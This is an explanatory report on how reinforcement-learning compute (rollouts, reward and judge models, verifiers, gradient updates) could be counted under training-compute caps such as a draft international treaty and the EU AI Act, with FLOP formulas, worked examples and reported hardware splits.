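# Counting reinforcement learning under a training-compute cap: rollouts, reward models and verifiers

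## How a training-compute cap works and where reinforcement learning spends compute

A training-compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train an AI model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations.

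Applying a training-compute cap requires deciding which operations count as training. For years that was fairly easy, because nearly all the compute went into one long stage of fitting the model to existing text. It is harder with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks. The model has to produce the attempts, and something has to score them, before any of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can change. Much of that work looks like inference, the ordinary running of a finished model for its users.

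### What a cap limits

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is a total, unlike FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which peaks at 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The draft treaty uses either the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so switching to lower precision doesn't reduce the count.

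A training-compute cap uses compute as a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training, and a test can reveal a dangerous capability only after the model exists. A developer can estimate compute before the run starts, and outsiders can check the estimate against the chips. Compute also costs money, so a cap falls mainly on the best-funded developers. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, sixteen of Nvidia's newer H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even at peak speed throughout.

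Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but the link is loose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites data on 231 language models in which larger training runs went with better prediction of text. Compute is a weaker guide to benchmark scores, and a poor one to performance on any single task. The compute needed for a given capability also falls each year, by about threefold according to an estimate cited by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute therefore pairs its proposed cap with restrictions on algorithmic research.

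The looseness matters more for reinforcement learning, because a small amount of reinforcement learning compute can improve a model a lot. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that had further training in reasoning and more time to think when answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. The additional training probably used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. Epoch AI is guessing that o1-high was built on GPT-4o, and some of the gain comes from the longer thinking. If the comparison is roughly right, omitting an operation from the reinforcement learning part of a count may matter more than omitting one from the rest.

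A cap also differs from the compute thresholds already in law. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but may still train and sell it. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and argue that compute alone should not decide which safeguards a model needs. The draft treaty uses both a threshold and a cap. It requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The two differ in what happens when a run exceeds the limit, but the terms are not always used that way. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses "compute threshold" for the quantity above which a treaty violation becomes possible.

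Compute therefore has to be counted more accurately under a cap than under thresholds of the European kind. Erben and colleagues see little problem if a developer records a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 4 × 10²⁵, because those thresholds are set a factor of ten apart. Under a cap, a factor of two can determine whether a run is lawful.

### One maths problem, one training step

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. Pre-training is the initial training on large datasets, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Post-training is all the training that follows, including reinforcement learning. Pre-training data already contains the tokens the model learns to predict, but a reinforcement learning dataset supplies only the questions, so the system has to generate the rest of its training material during training.

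*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such run in enough detail to follow. DeepSeek took a pre-trained model and trained it on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, coding and logic. One problem in the report is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1.

The model in training, called the policy, generates sixteen attempts at the question. Each attempt is a rollout, and generating them is called sampling. Sampling is partly random, so the rollouts differ. An obvious first step is to square both sides twice, which gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. A rollout that adds the four roots of this equation gets 0, which is wrong because squaring introduces false solutions. Only one of the roots satisfies the original equation, and the correct answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The rollout in DeepSeek's report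 reaches the four-root equation, then outputs "Wait, wait" and starts over. Such detours use many tokens, and DeepSeek allowed each rollout up to 32,768, later doubling the limit.

Next comes the grading. DeepSeek used a verifier, meaning a program or trained model that checks whether a rollout is correct. In this case it was a simple rule that compared the final answer, which the policy had to put in a box, with the known one. (A second rule rewarded the right format; the arithmetic below leaves it out.) Suppose that four of the sixteen attempts are right and score 1, while the other twelve score 0. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, turns each score into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

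advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

The weights change only at this stage, the gradient update. The system runs the attempts through the model forwards and then backwards to find out how each weight affects the probability of each token. It then shifts the weights to make the tokens in the four right attempts more likely and those in the other twelve less likely. To keep the update from going too far, the algorithm limits the credit it gives for any one change in probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. If all sixteen attempts had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for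 Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a group still uses its full generation budget.

The new weights then go back to the machines that generate attempts, so the next attempts come from a slightly different policy. Older attempts become outdated as the policy changes, so the developer has to keep sampling. DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions and 512 attempts, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. To save time, it sampled attempts in batches of 8,192 and split each batch across sixteen updates, so it didn't have to send new weights to the generating machines after every update.

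Many tasks have no short final answer to check. For these, developers may use a reward model, which is trained to score rollouts, or a judge model, which is a general language model prompted to do the grading. DeepSeek used reward models in a later stage of the same project to make the finished model more helpful and less harmful. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, and queried another of its models four times to label each pair. A reward model is one kind of auxiliary model, meaning any model that a developer trains to help train the policy. Auxiliary models use compute during their own training and again each time they score a rollout.

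### Generator, environment, trainer

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning system as three actors. The generator holds a copy of the policy and produces rollouts. The environment responds to them and returns a reward. The trainer uses the rollouts and rewards to perform a gradient update, then sends out the new weights. For the maths problem, the environment is little more than the answer check. For a programming task, it is a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs the policy's code against tests. One rollout may go back and forth between the generator and the sandbox dozens of times.

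The generator and the trainer can run on separate hardware. The generator needs the current weights and enough memory for the text it is producing. The trainer must also hold gradients and the optimiser's running statistics, which take a lot of memory. The generator sends finished rollouts to the trainer, and the trainer sends back new weights. The generator can therefore use the same software that companies use to serve customers, on any suitable chips available. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, 192 GPUs (the chips on which most AI models run) generated rollouts and 64 trained the model, so an inspector who saw only the trainer would have seen a quarter of the chips.

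Other developers have separated the parts further. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of training machines, a larger group for generation, and a separate cluster for verification. For *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a model that operates a computer, the developers split 512 GPUs evenly between training and rollouts and ran the environments on other machines. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), machines that generate rollouts can join or leave during a run without interrupting it. *AuroraRL* (2026) uses one central trainer and spreads its generators over several regions and cloud companies, on a mixture of newer and older chips.

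### Which of these operations are training?

One can reasonably argue that sampling is not training, because no weights change while the generator runs and the chip performs the same kind of calculation as it would for a customer. Gholipour and colleagues accept that the software is the same but argue that a rollout "is not ordinary serving". The trainer decides which questions the generator receives and when, the next update has nothing to learn from without the rollouts, and the generator's token probabilities have to agree with the trainer's own. This second view seems stronger on function. But developers also have to be able to apply a counting rule and inspectors have to be able to check it, and sampling's physical resemblance to inference makes both difficult.

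Three rules cover most of the possible ways to count reinforcement learning compute toward a cap. A gradient-only count includes only gradient updates to the policy. A sampling-inclusive count adds the generation of rollouts. A whole-pipeline count includes both of these, plus scoring calls and the training of auxiliary models.

| Operation | Gradient-only | Sampling-inclusive | Whole-pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
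| Gradient updates to the policy | counted | counted | counted |
| Generating rollouts | left out | counted | counted |
| Scoring calls to reward models, verifiers and judge models | left out | left out | counted |
| Training auxiliary models | left out | left out | counted |

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) writes the compute of a post-training run as the sum of search (generating rollouts), learning (updating the policy) and reward (running any model that does the scoring). The gradient-only count includes just the learning term, and the sampling-inclusive count adds search. The whole-pipeline count is larger than the sum of all three terms because it also includes training the reward model.

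Developers' reports don't agree on a rule either. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares methods by the FLOP of their updates and explicitly excludes generation. This is close to a gradient-only count, but for some methods it also includes updates to a critic, an auxiliary model that estimates how well an attempt is going. *Thomson* (2026), which follows the European Commission's guidelines, adds a separate entry for the 32 GPUs that ran judge models throughout each reinforcement-learning stage. Different counting rules can produce very different totals. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), rollouts and grading together account for more than half of the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger model.

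When the EU drafted its AI Act, rule-writers could ignore post-training compute because pre-training made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning (further training of a pre-trained model) usually took about 1% of pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. They recommended leaving post-training out of the count. That advice was sensible at 1%, because even if sampling and scoring had tripled the post-training figure, the total would have risen by about 2%, far less than the ordinary error in such estimates.

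Post-training's share of compute has since grown. Erben and colleagues estimate fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training compute for Meta's Llama 3, but post-training at roughly 20% of the budget for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth at that rate cannot last long, but two tenfold increases are enough to take a training stage from 1% of today's pre-training compute to 100%.

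The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, meant for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Compute used to train those models earlier does not count towards this limit. How much more reinforcement learning a developer can do on such a model depends on which of the three counts is used.

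## Listing and measuring the operations in a reinforcement-learning run

Whichever count a rule uses, a developer also has to know how many operations each part of a run takes. This can mostly be calculated from the size of each model in the run and the number of tokens that passed through it. If a developer trains once on everything it samples, generating attempts takes a quarter of the operations in sampling and updates combined, though it often takes most of the time and most of the chips. This conflicts with the common belief that generation accounts for most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

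### What runs during a training step

*Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a training step into decoding, prefill and training. In decoding, a model writes text one token at a time. In prefill, it processes existing text in one pass. Training adds a backward pass.

Sampling is mostly decoding, with some prefill because the policy has to process the question before it can answer. The prefill is trivial for a short maths problem, but an agent that reads files and runs commands also has to process every result added to its context. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the number of tool calls rose from 20 to 51 during training and the work shifted towards prefill.

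The tools and environments run mostly on ordinary processors. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with more than 4,000 sandboxes open at once, testing each program on up to 15 cases. If every sandbox had a processor core continuously performing 10¹¹ operations per second, all 4,000 together would do less than half the work of one modern GPU at peak speed. The exceptions are environments that contain a GPU, for instance to test GPU code, or that call another language model.

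Scoring can take almost no compute or a great deal. A rule that compares two answers takes almost none. A reward model or judge model has to process the attempt, which is prefill, and a judge that also generates an explanation of its verdict has to decode. For INTELLECT-3's maths problems, a symbolic checker graded the answers first, and a 7-billion-parameter judge then rechecked those marked wrong, so the number of judge calls depended on how often the policy failed.

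The update needs probabilities as well as scores. The algorithm compares the policy's current probability for each token with its probability at the time of sampling. In the training loop that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, the system records the earlier probabilities while it samples, which costs nothing extra. The developers of *INTELLECT-2* found their generator's figures numerically unstable and ran a separate forward pass on the training machines instead. If the algorithm also penalises drift from a reference model, that model needs its own forward pass. Some recipes drop the penalty and save the pass, including the one that Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used for the maths models in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*

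The developer then runs the gradient update on the attempts it keeps. Some algorithms, such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), normally also train a critic, or value function. The newer GRPO algorithm does not use one. Training a critic as large as the policy takes as many operations as training the policy, and the critic also needs a forward pass to make its predictions.

A developer who lists only the operations in this loop will miss work that happens outside it. Before training INTELLECT-3, Senghaas and colleagues estimated the difficulty of their maths, coding, science and logic problems by having 4-billion-parameter models attempt each one 8 or 16 times, about 890,000 attempts in total. During training, they ran benchmark tests on the machines that generated the rollouts, mixed in with the training requests. INTELLECT-2 relied on outside contributors to generate its rollouts, so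 validators repeated some of the computation to catch cheating.

### Operations per token

When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parameters are active for each token. INTELLECT-3, for example, has 106 billion parameters but uses 12 billion for any one token. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so an update, which includes both, takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, uses the same rules.

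N is the number of active parameters in the policy, T is the number of tokens it samples, and f is the kept fraction, the share of sampled tokens used in gradient updates.

| Stream | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 2NT |
| Processing prompts and tool results | 2N per token |
| Running tools and environments | negligible, unless they contain a GPU or a model |
| Scoring with a model of M active parameters | 2M per token read or written |
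| Recomputing the policy's probabilities | 2N per token |
| Reference-model pass | 2N per token |
| Gradient updates | 6NfT for each pass over the kept attempts |
| Value function with V active parameters | 2V per token to predict, 6V per token to train |

The number of training passes over the data is easy to miscount. INTELLECT-2 performed eight optimiser steps on each batch of 4,096 attempts, but each step used a different 512, so the run trained on each attempt once. A PPO recipe with four epochs trains on each attempt four times and uses 24 FLOP per parameter per token.

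The formulas leave out attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) estimates that generating L tokens takes about n × d × L² FLOP for attention in addition to the 2NL already counted, where n is the number of layers and d is the width of the attention output. For a 40-billion-parameter policy with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, attention would add about 6% at 10,000 tokens and about 60% at 100,000. Epoch AI's formula for an attention layer gives twice as much for the same context length, so a rule that includes attention has to specify which formula to use. Attention increases the compute for sampling and for updates by about the same proportion, so it raises the total without much changing the split between them.

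Counts can also omit prompt processing, or prefill. The inference formula from Ellis-Mohr and colleagues includes attention over the prompt but not the 2N FLOP that each prompt token requires in the rest of the model. The omission is negligible for a 200-token question with a 10,000-token answer, but it matters for a coding agent whose context fills up with file contents and test results. Interruptions add more prefill. One system that Chen and colleagues tested paused slow attempts and discarded their stored intermediate results, so it had to reprocess all of the text so far when it resumed them, which a count of the tokens in finished attempts would have missed.

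Updates can also take more than 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass, as both INTELLECT runs did. Full recomputation amounts to another forward pass and raises the total from 6 to 8. INTELLECT-2 combined it with a separate pass for probabilities and a penalty for drift from a reference model, so each token it trained on probably took about 12 FLOP per parameter, twice the textbook figure.

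### How much of the work is generation?

Leave scoring aside for a moment. Sampling takes 2NT operations, and one pass of updates over the kept attempts takes 6NfT. N and T cancel out, so sampling's share of the two together is:

2 / (2 + 6f)

Generation's share of these operations is 25% if the developer trains on all the sampled tokens (f = 1), 50% if f is one third, and 77% if f is one tenth. Generation therefore accounts for most of the operations only if the developer discards more than two thirds of the sampled tokens. Extra training work lowers the share. It falls to 8% with four passes over all the tokens, and it would be 14% at INTELLECT-2's 12 FLOP per parameter for a run that kept all its attempts.

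Papers nevertheless tend to describe generation as the largest part of a training run, and they usually measure it by time. The abstract of *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says that rollouts can take up to 70% of training time. The paper later says that rollouts consume "70% of the computational resources", but the accompanying chart shows a breakdown of time.

Time isn't proportional to operations because decoding leaves much of a chip's computing capacity unused. For every new token, the chip has to load the model's parameters from memory. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and reads 3 × 10¹² bytes per second could perform about 670 operations in the time it takes to load one 16-bit parameter, but a single attempt needs only two. The chip would have to work on more than 300 attempts at once to use its full capacity. It often can't, because each attempt also needs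 memory for its own intermediate results, which the chip has to load as well. Prefill and training are much less limited by memory loading because they process all the tokens of an attempt together.

Generating attempts can take much more chip time than running the policy over them again to get their probabilities. The number of operations is about equal, since the same model makes a forward pass over the same tokens each time. Yang and colleagues reconstructed one training step of 2,048 attempts for each of two 1.5-billion-parameter models. On Nvidia A6000 chips, generating the attempts took 1.60 chip-hours for one model and 2.46 for the other. Running the policy over them again took 0.14 and 0.32 chip-hours, so generation used 8 to 11 times as much chip time. With larger batches the ratio fell to between 5 and 6.

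Waiting makes a run longer without adding operations. Zhang and colleagues examined a batch of 512 attempts in which 80% finished within 3,000 tokens, while the longest 5% could run to the limit. If generation and training take turns, most chips sit idle until the slowest attempt is done. Zhang and colleagues cut the idle share from 74% to less than 6% by grouping attempts of similar length. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that idle time can reach 60% of a training step for a 4-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training framework that avoids much of the waiting by running generation and training at the same time on separate chips.

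### A worked run

Suppose a developer has a policy with 40 billion active parameters. The policy makes 16 attempts at each of a million prompts, averaging 10,000 tokens per attempt, so T is 1.6 × 10¹¹ tokens. An existing judge model with 200 billion active parameters reads every attempt once. The developer then trains the policy on all the attempts in a single pass.

- Sampling: 2 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10¹¹) = 1.28 × 10²² FLOP
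- Updates: 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10¹¹) = 3.84 × 10²² FLOP
- Judging: 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10¹¹) = 6.4 × 10²² FLOP

The judge accounts for more than half of the total, although it only reads, because it is five times the size of the policy. It uses 400 billion FLOP to read a token, while the policy uses 320 billion to generate a token and train on it. The estimate is sensitive to how much the judge reads and writes. If it read only the last 500 tokens of each attempt, judging would take 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a twentieth as much. If it read everything and also wrote a 1,000-token verdict, judging would take a tenth more FLOP.

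To convert operations into chip time, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide by the chip's peak speed and by its utilisation, the share of that peak which the workload achieves:

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

If each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and utilisation is 5% for sampling and 30% for updates, sampling takes about 71,000 chip-hours and updates take about 36,000. Sampling accounts for a quarter of the operations in these two streams but two thirds of the chip time. If the judge also processes its input at 30% utilisation, it takes another 59,000 chip-hours.

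If the developer keeps only a quarter of the sampled tokens, sampling takes as much compute as before. Judging does too, because the developer needs the scores to decide which attempts to keep. Only the compute for updates falls, to 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP and about 9,000 chip-hours.

| | Everything kept | A quarter kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-only count | 3.84 × 10²² | 0.96 × 10²² |
| Sampling-inclusive count | 5.12 × 10²² | 2.24 × 10²² |
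| Whole-pipeline count | 11.52 × 10²² | 8.64 × 10²² |
| Sampling's share of sampling and update operations | 25% | 57% |
| Sampling's share of sampling and update chip-hours | 67% | 89% |

The whole-pipeline count is three times the gradient-only count when the developer keeps every rollout and nine times when it keeps a quarter, so no single factor converts one count into another. Keeping a quarter also cuts the gradient-only count by three quarters while the developer does the same amount of sampling, which gives developers a way to exploit a narrow count. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP, the run that keeps every rollout would be lawful on the two narrower counts but unlawful on the whole-pipeline count.

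### Splits that developers have reported

Published splits between generation and training are hard to compare because some are measured in operations and others in time or chips, and papers often call all three "compute".

INTELLECT-2 is the main example of a run measured in operations. Its generating machines performed on average 4.5 times as many FLOP as its training machines, or 82% of the total, although *INTELLECT-2* doesn't explain how the developers counted them. By the share formula, a ratio of 4.5 requires a kept fraction of about 7%, or about 4% if each trained token took 12 FLOP per parameter. The developers discarded the attempts at a question when all of them earned the same reward, and the system kept sampling until it had a full batch of useful ones. But they had also removed questions that were too easy or too hard before the run began, so it would be surprising if they then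 discarded more than nine tenths of what they sampled. They may have estimated the FLOP from the capacity of the contributed chips, in which case the figure overstates generation's share of the operations.

For its successor, Senghaas and colleagues report that 44 of 60 machines, each with eight GPUs, generated attempts and the other 16 trained the model, a split chosen for the best throughput. A step took about 1,500 seconds. Without updates to the generator's weights during attempts, a step took more than twice as long, so a batch of the same size occupied the 480 chips, busy or idle, for more than twice as long.

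Chen and colleagues give enough detail about one experiment to compare chips with operations. They used 192 GPUs for generating and 64 for training, and write that the generator "uses 3x the trainer's compute", meaning three times as many chips. The training chips ran at 10.5% utilisation and waited 30% of the time. If the 10.5% applies only to the time they were working, they did as much arithmetic as five chips would at full speed. Generating the attempts used for training takes a third as many operations as training on them, so this work used less than 1% of the generating chips' capacity. The system also discarded 60% of the attempts it started. Even if all of those had run to full length, the generator's utilisation would have been only about 2%, or 3% if the 10.5% is an average that includes the waiting. If 40% of the tokens were kept, sampling would account for 45% of the run's operations,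 compared with 75% of its chips.

Another experiment with a model of the same size used 24 chips for generation and 32, later 48, for training. Generation was still the bottleneck, and the trainer was idle 30 to 60% of the time. So for models of the same size, generation's share of the chips ranged from a third to three quarters. A third experiment, with a model called GLM-5, split the chips evenly, but the policy solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, so those attempts gave no training signal. If the developers kept at most 45% of the tokens, sampling was at least 43% of the operations.

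How the time is split depends heavily on the length of the attempts. Xi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and varied the maximum length from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Generation took more than 70% of the time once the limit exceeded 8,000. By the formulas above, longer attempts increase the compute for sampling and updates in the same proportion, so generation's growing share of the time reflects slower decoding and longer waits.

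*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives timings for one PPO step with a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs. They look like rough planning figures, but they cover more of the streams than most sources do. Generation takes 30 to 45 seconds, reward scoring 5 to 8, the reference pass 4 to 6, and updates 8 to 12. Generation therefore takes over 60% of the time. But it accounts for only 8% of the operations in sampling and updates, because the recipe makes four passes over the data. If each GPU has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the timings imply utilisation of 0.5% or less for generation and 14 to 22% for updates.

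| Run | Unit | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|
| *INTELLECT-2* | operations, method not stated | 82% |
| Senghaas and colleagues | chips | 73% |
| Chen and colleagues, four set-ups above | chips | 33%, 43%, 50% and 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues, attempts of up to 16,000 tokens | time | up to 70% |
| Xi and colleagues, limit above 8,000 tokens | time | over 70% |
| Yang and colleagues, two models | chip-hours | 61% and 69%, or 52 to 53% with larger batches |

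Developers report scoring much less often. *StageBreaker* (2026) has one measurement, from reinforcement learning on a video-generation model. The reward model had two of the six GPUs to itself but kept them busy for only 36% of each step, so scoring used about 12% of the available chip time. Its share of the operations could be higher or lower, depending on how efficiently each stage used its chips.

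These figures support the claim that generation takes most of the time when attempts are long, but not that it generally accounts for most of the operations. For a cap measured in FLOP, the fraction of attempts kept and the number of passes matter more than any of the reported splits, but developers publish those two numbers less often.

### Counting from the architecture or from the hardware

An architecture-based count multiplies parameters by tokens, as in the worked run, while a hardware-based count multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. The European Commission's guidelines provide formulas for both. Epoch AI prefers the architecture-based count when it has enough information, because a hardware-based count usually requires guessing the utilisation.

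That guess is fairly safe for pre-training, because Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large distributed runs at 30 to 50%, so a wrong guess can't change the result much. It is less safe for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu, who also work at Epoch AI, assume 15 to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning on the H800, a chip with slower connections than the more common H100. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20% in the main text of their article and 1 to 10% in the appendix, and don't explain the difference. The estimate of 1 to 3% for the generating chips in Chen and colleagues' experiment fits the lower range better, but the 10.5% for the training chips would fit the higher one.

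Consider what this does to the worked run. An auditor learns that sampling and updates took 107,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At full speed, those chips would have performed 3.84 × 10²³ operations. The auditor has to choose a utilisation:

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|
| 30 to 50% (large training runs) | 1.2 to 1.9 × 10²³ |
| 5 to 20% (reinforcement learning, main text) | 1.9 to 7.7 × 10²² |
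| 1 to 10% (reinforcement learning, appendix) | 0.4 to 3.8 × 10²² |

The architecture-based count is 5.1 × 10²² operations, implying an average utilisation of 13%. An auditor who applied the usual figures for pre-training would conclude that the run had exceeded a limit of 10²³ when it had used about half of it. An auditor who relied on the appendix would underestimate the total even at the top of the range. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of fifty. That spread may be tolerable in a database of historical trends, where Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is accurate to within a factor of three, but it is too wide for enforcing a cap.

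An auditor can get a better estimate by treating sampling and training separately. This is simplest when they run on different chips, as in INTELLECT-3 or with Miles, because each pool then has its own chip-hours and its own plausible range of utilisation. When both share the same chips, the developer has to log how long each stage took. The auditor also needs to know the arithmetic precision used in each stage. In three of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the generator used 8-bit arithmetic and the trainer 16-bit. Denain and Wu take the H800's peak as about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit and 1.0 × 10¹⁵ in 16-bit, so using the wrong peak would put a hardware estimate off by up to half.

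Architecture-based counts avoid the guess about utilisation but need complete token records. Those for updates often exist already. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* took its update FLOP figures from an estimator built into veRL, a widely used open-source training framework that logs them in every run. The figures were precise enough to show that the paper's method used between 1.01 and 1.21 times as many update FLOP per step as GRPO, depending on the task. To count generation as well, a developer would have to record every token the generator processes, including prompts, tool results, abandoned attempts and text reprocessed after an interruption.

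Hardware records help check such logs, but they are less useful for sampling than for updates. If a developer's declared updates implied 3% utilisation of the training chips, when similar trainers reach 20 or 30%, an auditor would have reason to ask what else the chips had been doing. On the chips used for sampling, 3% would look normal even if the developer had left half of the tokens out of the log.

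## What existing rules and treaty drafts say about these operations

The main legal definitions of training compute don't mention rollouts, though several include reinforcement learning. The European Commission has issued detailed guidance on which operations to count. But developers mostly have to infer whether to count sampling, or a judge model's scoring of every attempt, from wording written for other kinds of work. That inference is fairly safe for sampling under the European guidance, and much less safe for scoring, which was the largest item in the worked run.

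### What counts as training

The most detailed text is the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explains how the Commission reads the EU AI Act. The annex defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model. The narrower definition therefore applies to the 10²³ FLOP threshold that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the cumulative one to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

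The cumulative definition rests on recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital covers work done before deployment to make the model more capable, and its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The European Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change too fast, so it tells providers (the Act's term for companies that put a model on the market) to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The recital mentions only activities before deployment, but the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as one lifecycle and expects the provider to track compute throughout, so reinforcement learning on a model already on the market probably adds to the total.

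The European Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it can fine providers from 2 August 2026. It has said it will revise the guidelines when experience or technology requires. In May 2026 its publication page still offered the July 2025 version.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play". The treaty's limits of 10²⁴ FLOP for training, 10²³ for post-training and 10²² for unmonitored runs depend on this definition.

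Each of these limits applies to a single run, and Articles II and IV, which contain the definitions and limits, have no rule for adding runs together. A developer could present five reinforcement-learning stages of 9 × 10²² FLOP each, totalling 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, as five lawful post-training runs. The inspectors who approve runs could reject this, and the treaty's technical body could propose a tighter definition, but the draft gives neither a test for where one run ends and the next begins.

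California and New York avoid that problem by naming the later stages of training. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws impose duties such as publishing safety information, but neither prohibits a training run because of its size.

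Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's original Act also covered any model made by knowledge distillation from a frontier model, meaning it was trained on the stronger model's outputs. For other models, the Act required more than $100 million in compute costs as well as 10²⁶ operations. The legislature dropped both provisions, so the definition now depends only on the operation count. California's definition may change too. The law reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the department to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update it.

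Two sets of proposed principles have no legal force but are more detailed than the American statutes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, published its *Issue Brief* in 2024. The brief does not mention reinforcement learning, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Casper, Bailey and Schreier wrote *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) partly in reply. They want developers to count everything they spend "upstream of the final AI system", because a narrow count gives developers a reason to move work outside it.

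### Are rollouts in the count?

The Commission's annex mentions neither reinforcement learning nor rollouts. Its closest rule requires a provider that trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible to count the forward passes used to generate it, including those for data it discarded. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the forward passes for all 100.

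Rollouts fit this rule well because the policy generates them, they are normally private, and the developer trains on some and discards the rest. Even if "synthetic data" means only a dataset prepared before training starts, the general rule about compute that contributes to capabilities would still cover rollouts. So developers seem to have to count at least the compute used for sampling toward the 10²⁵ threshold, including discarded attempts, although no sentence in the annex applies the rule to reinforcement learning.

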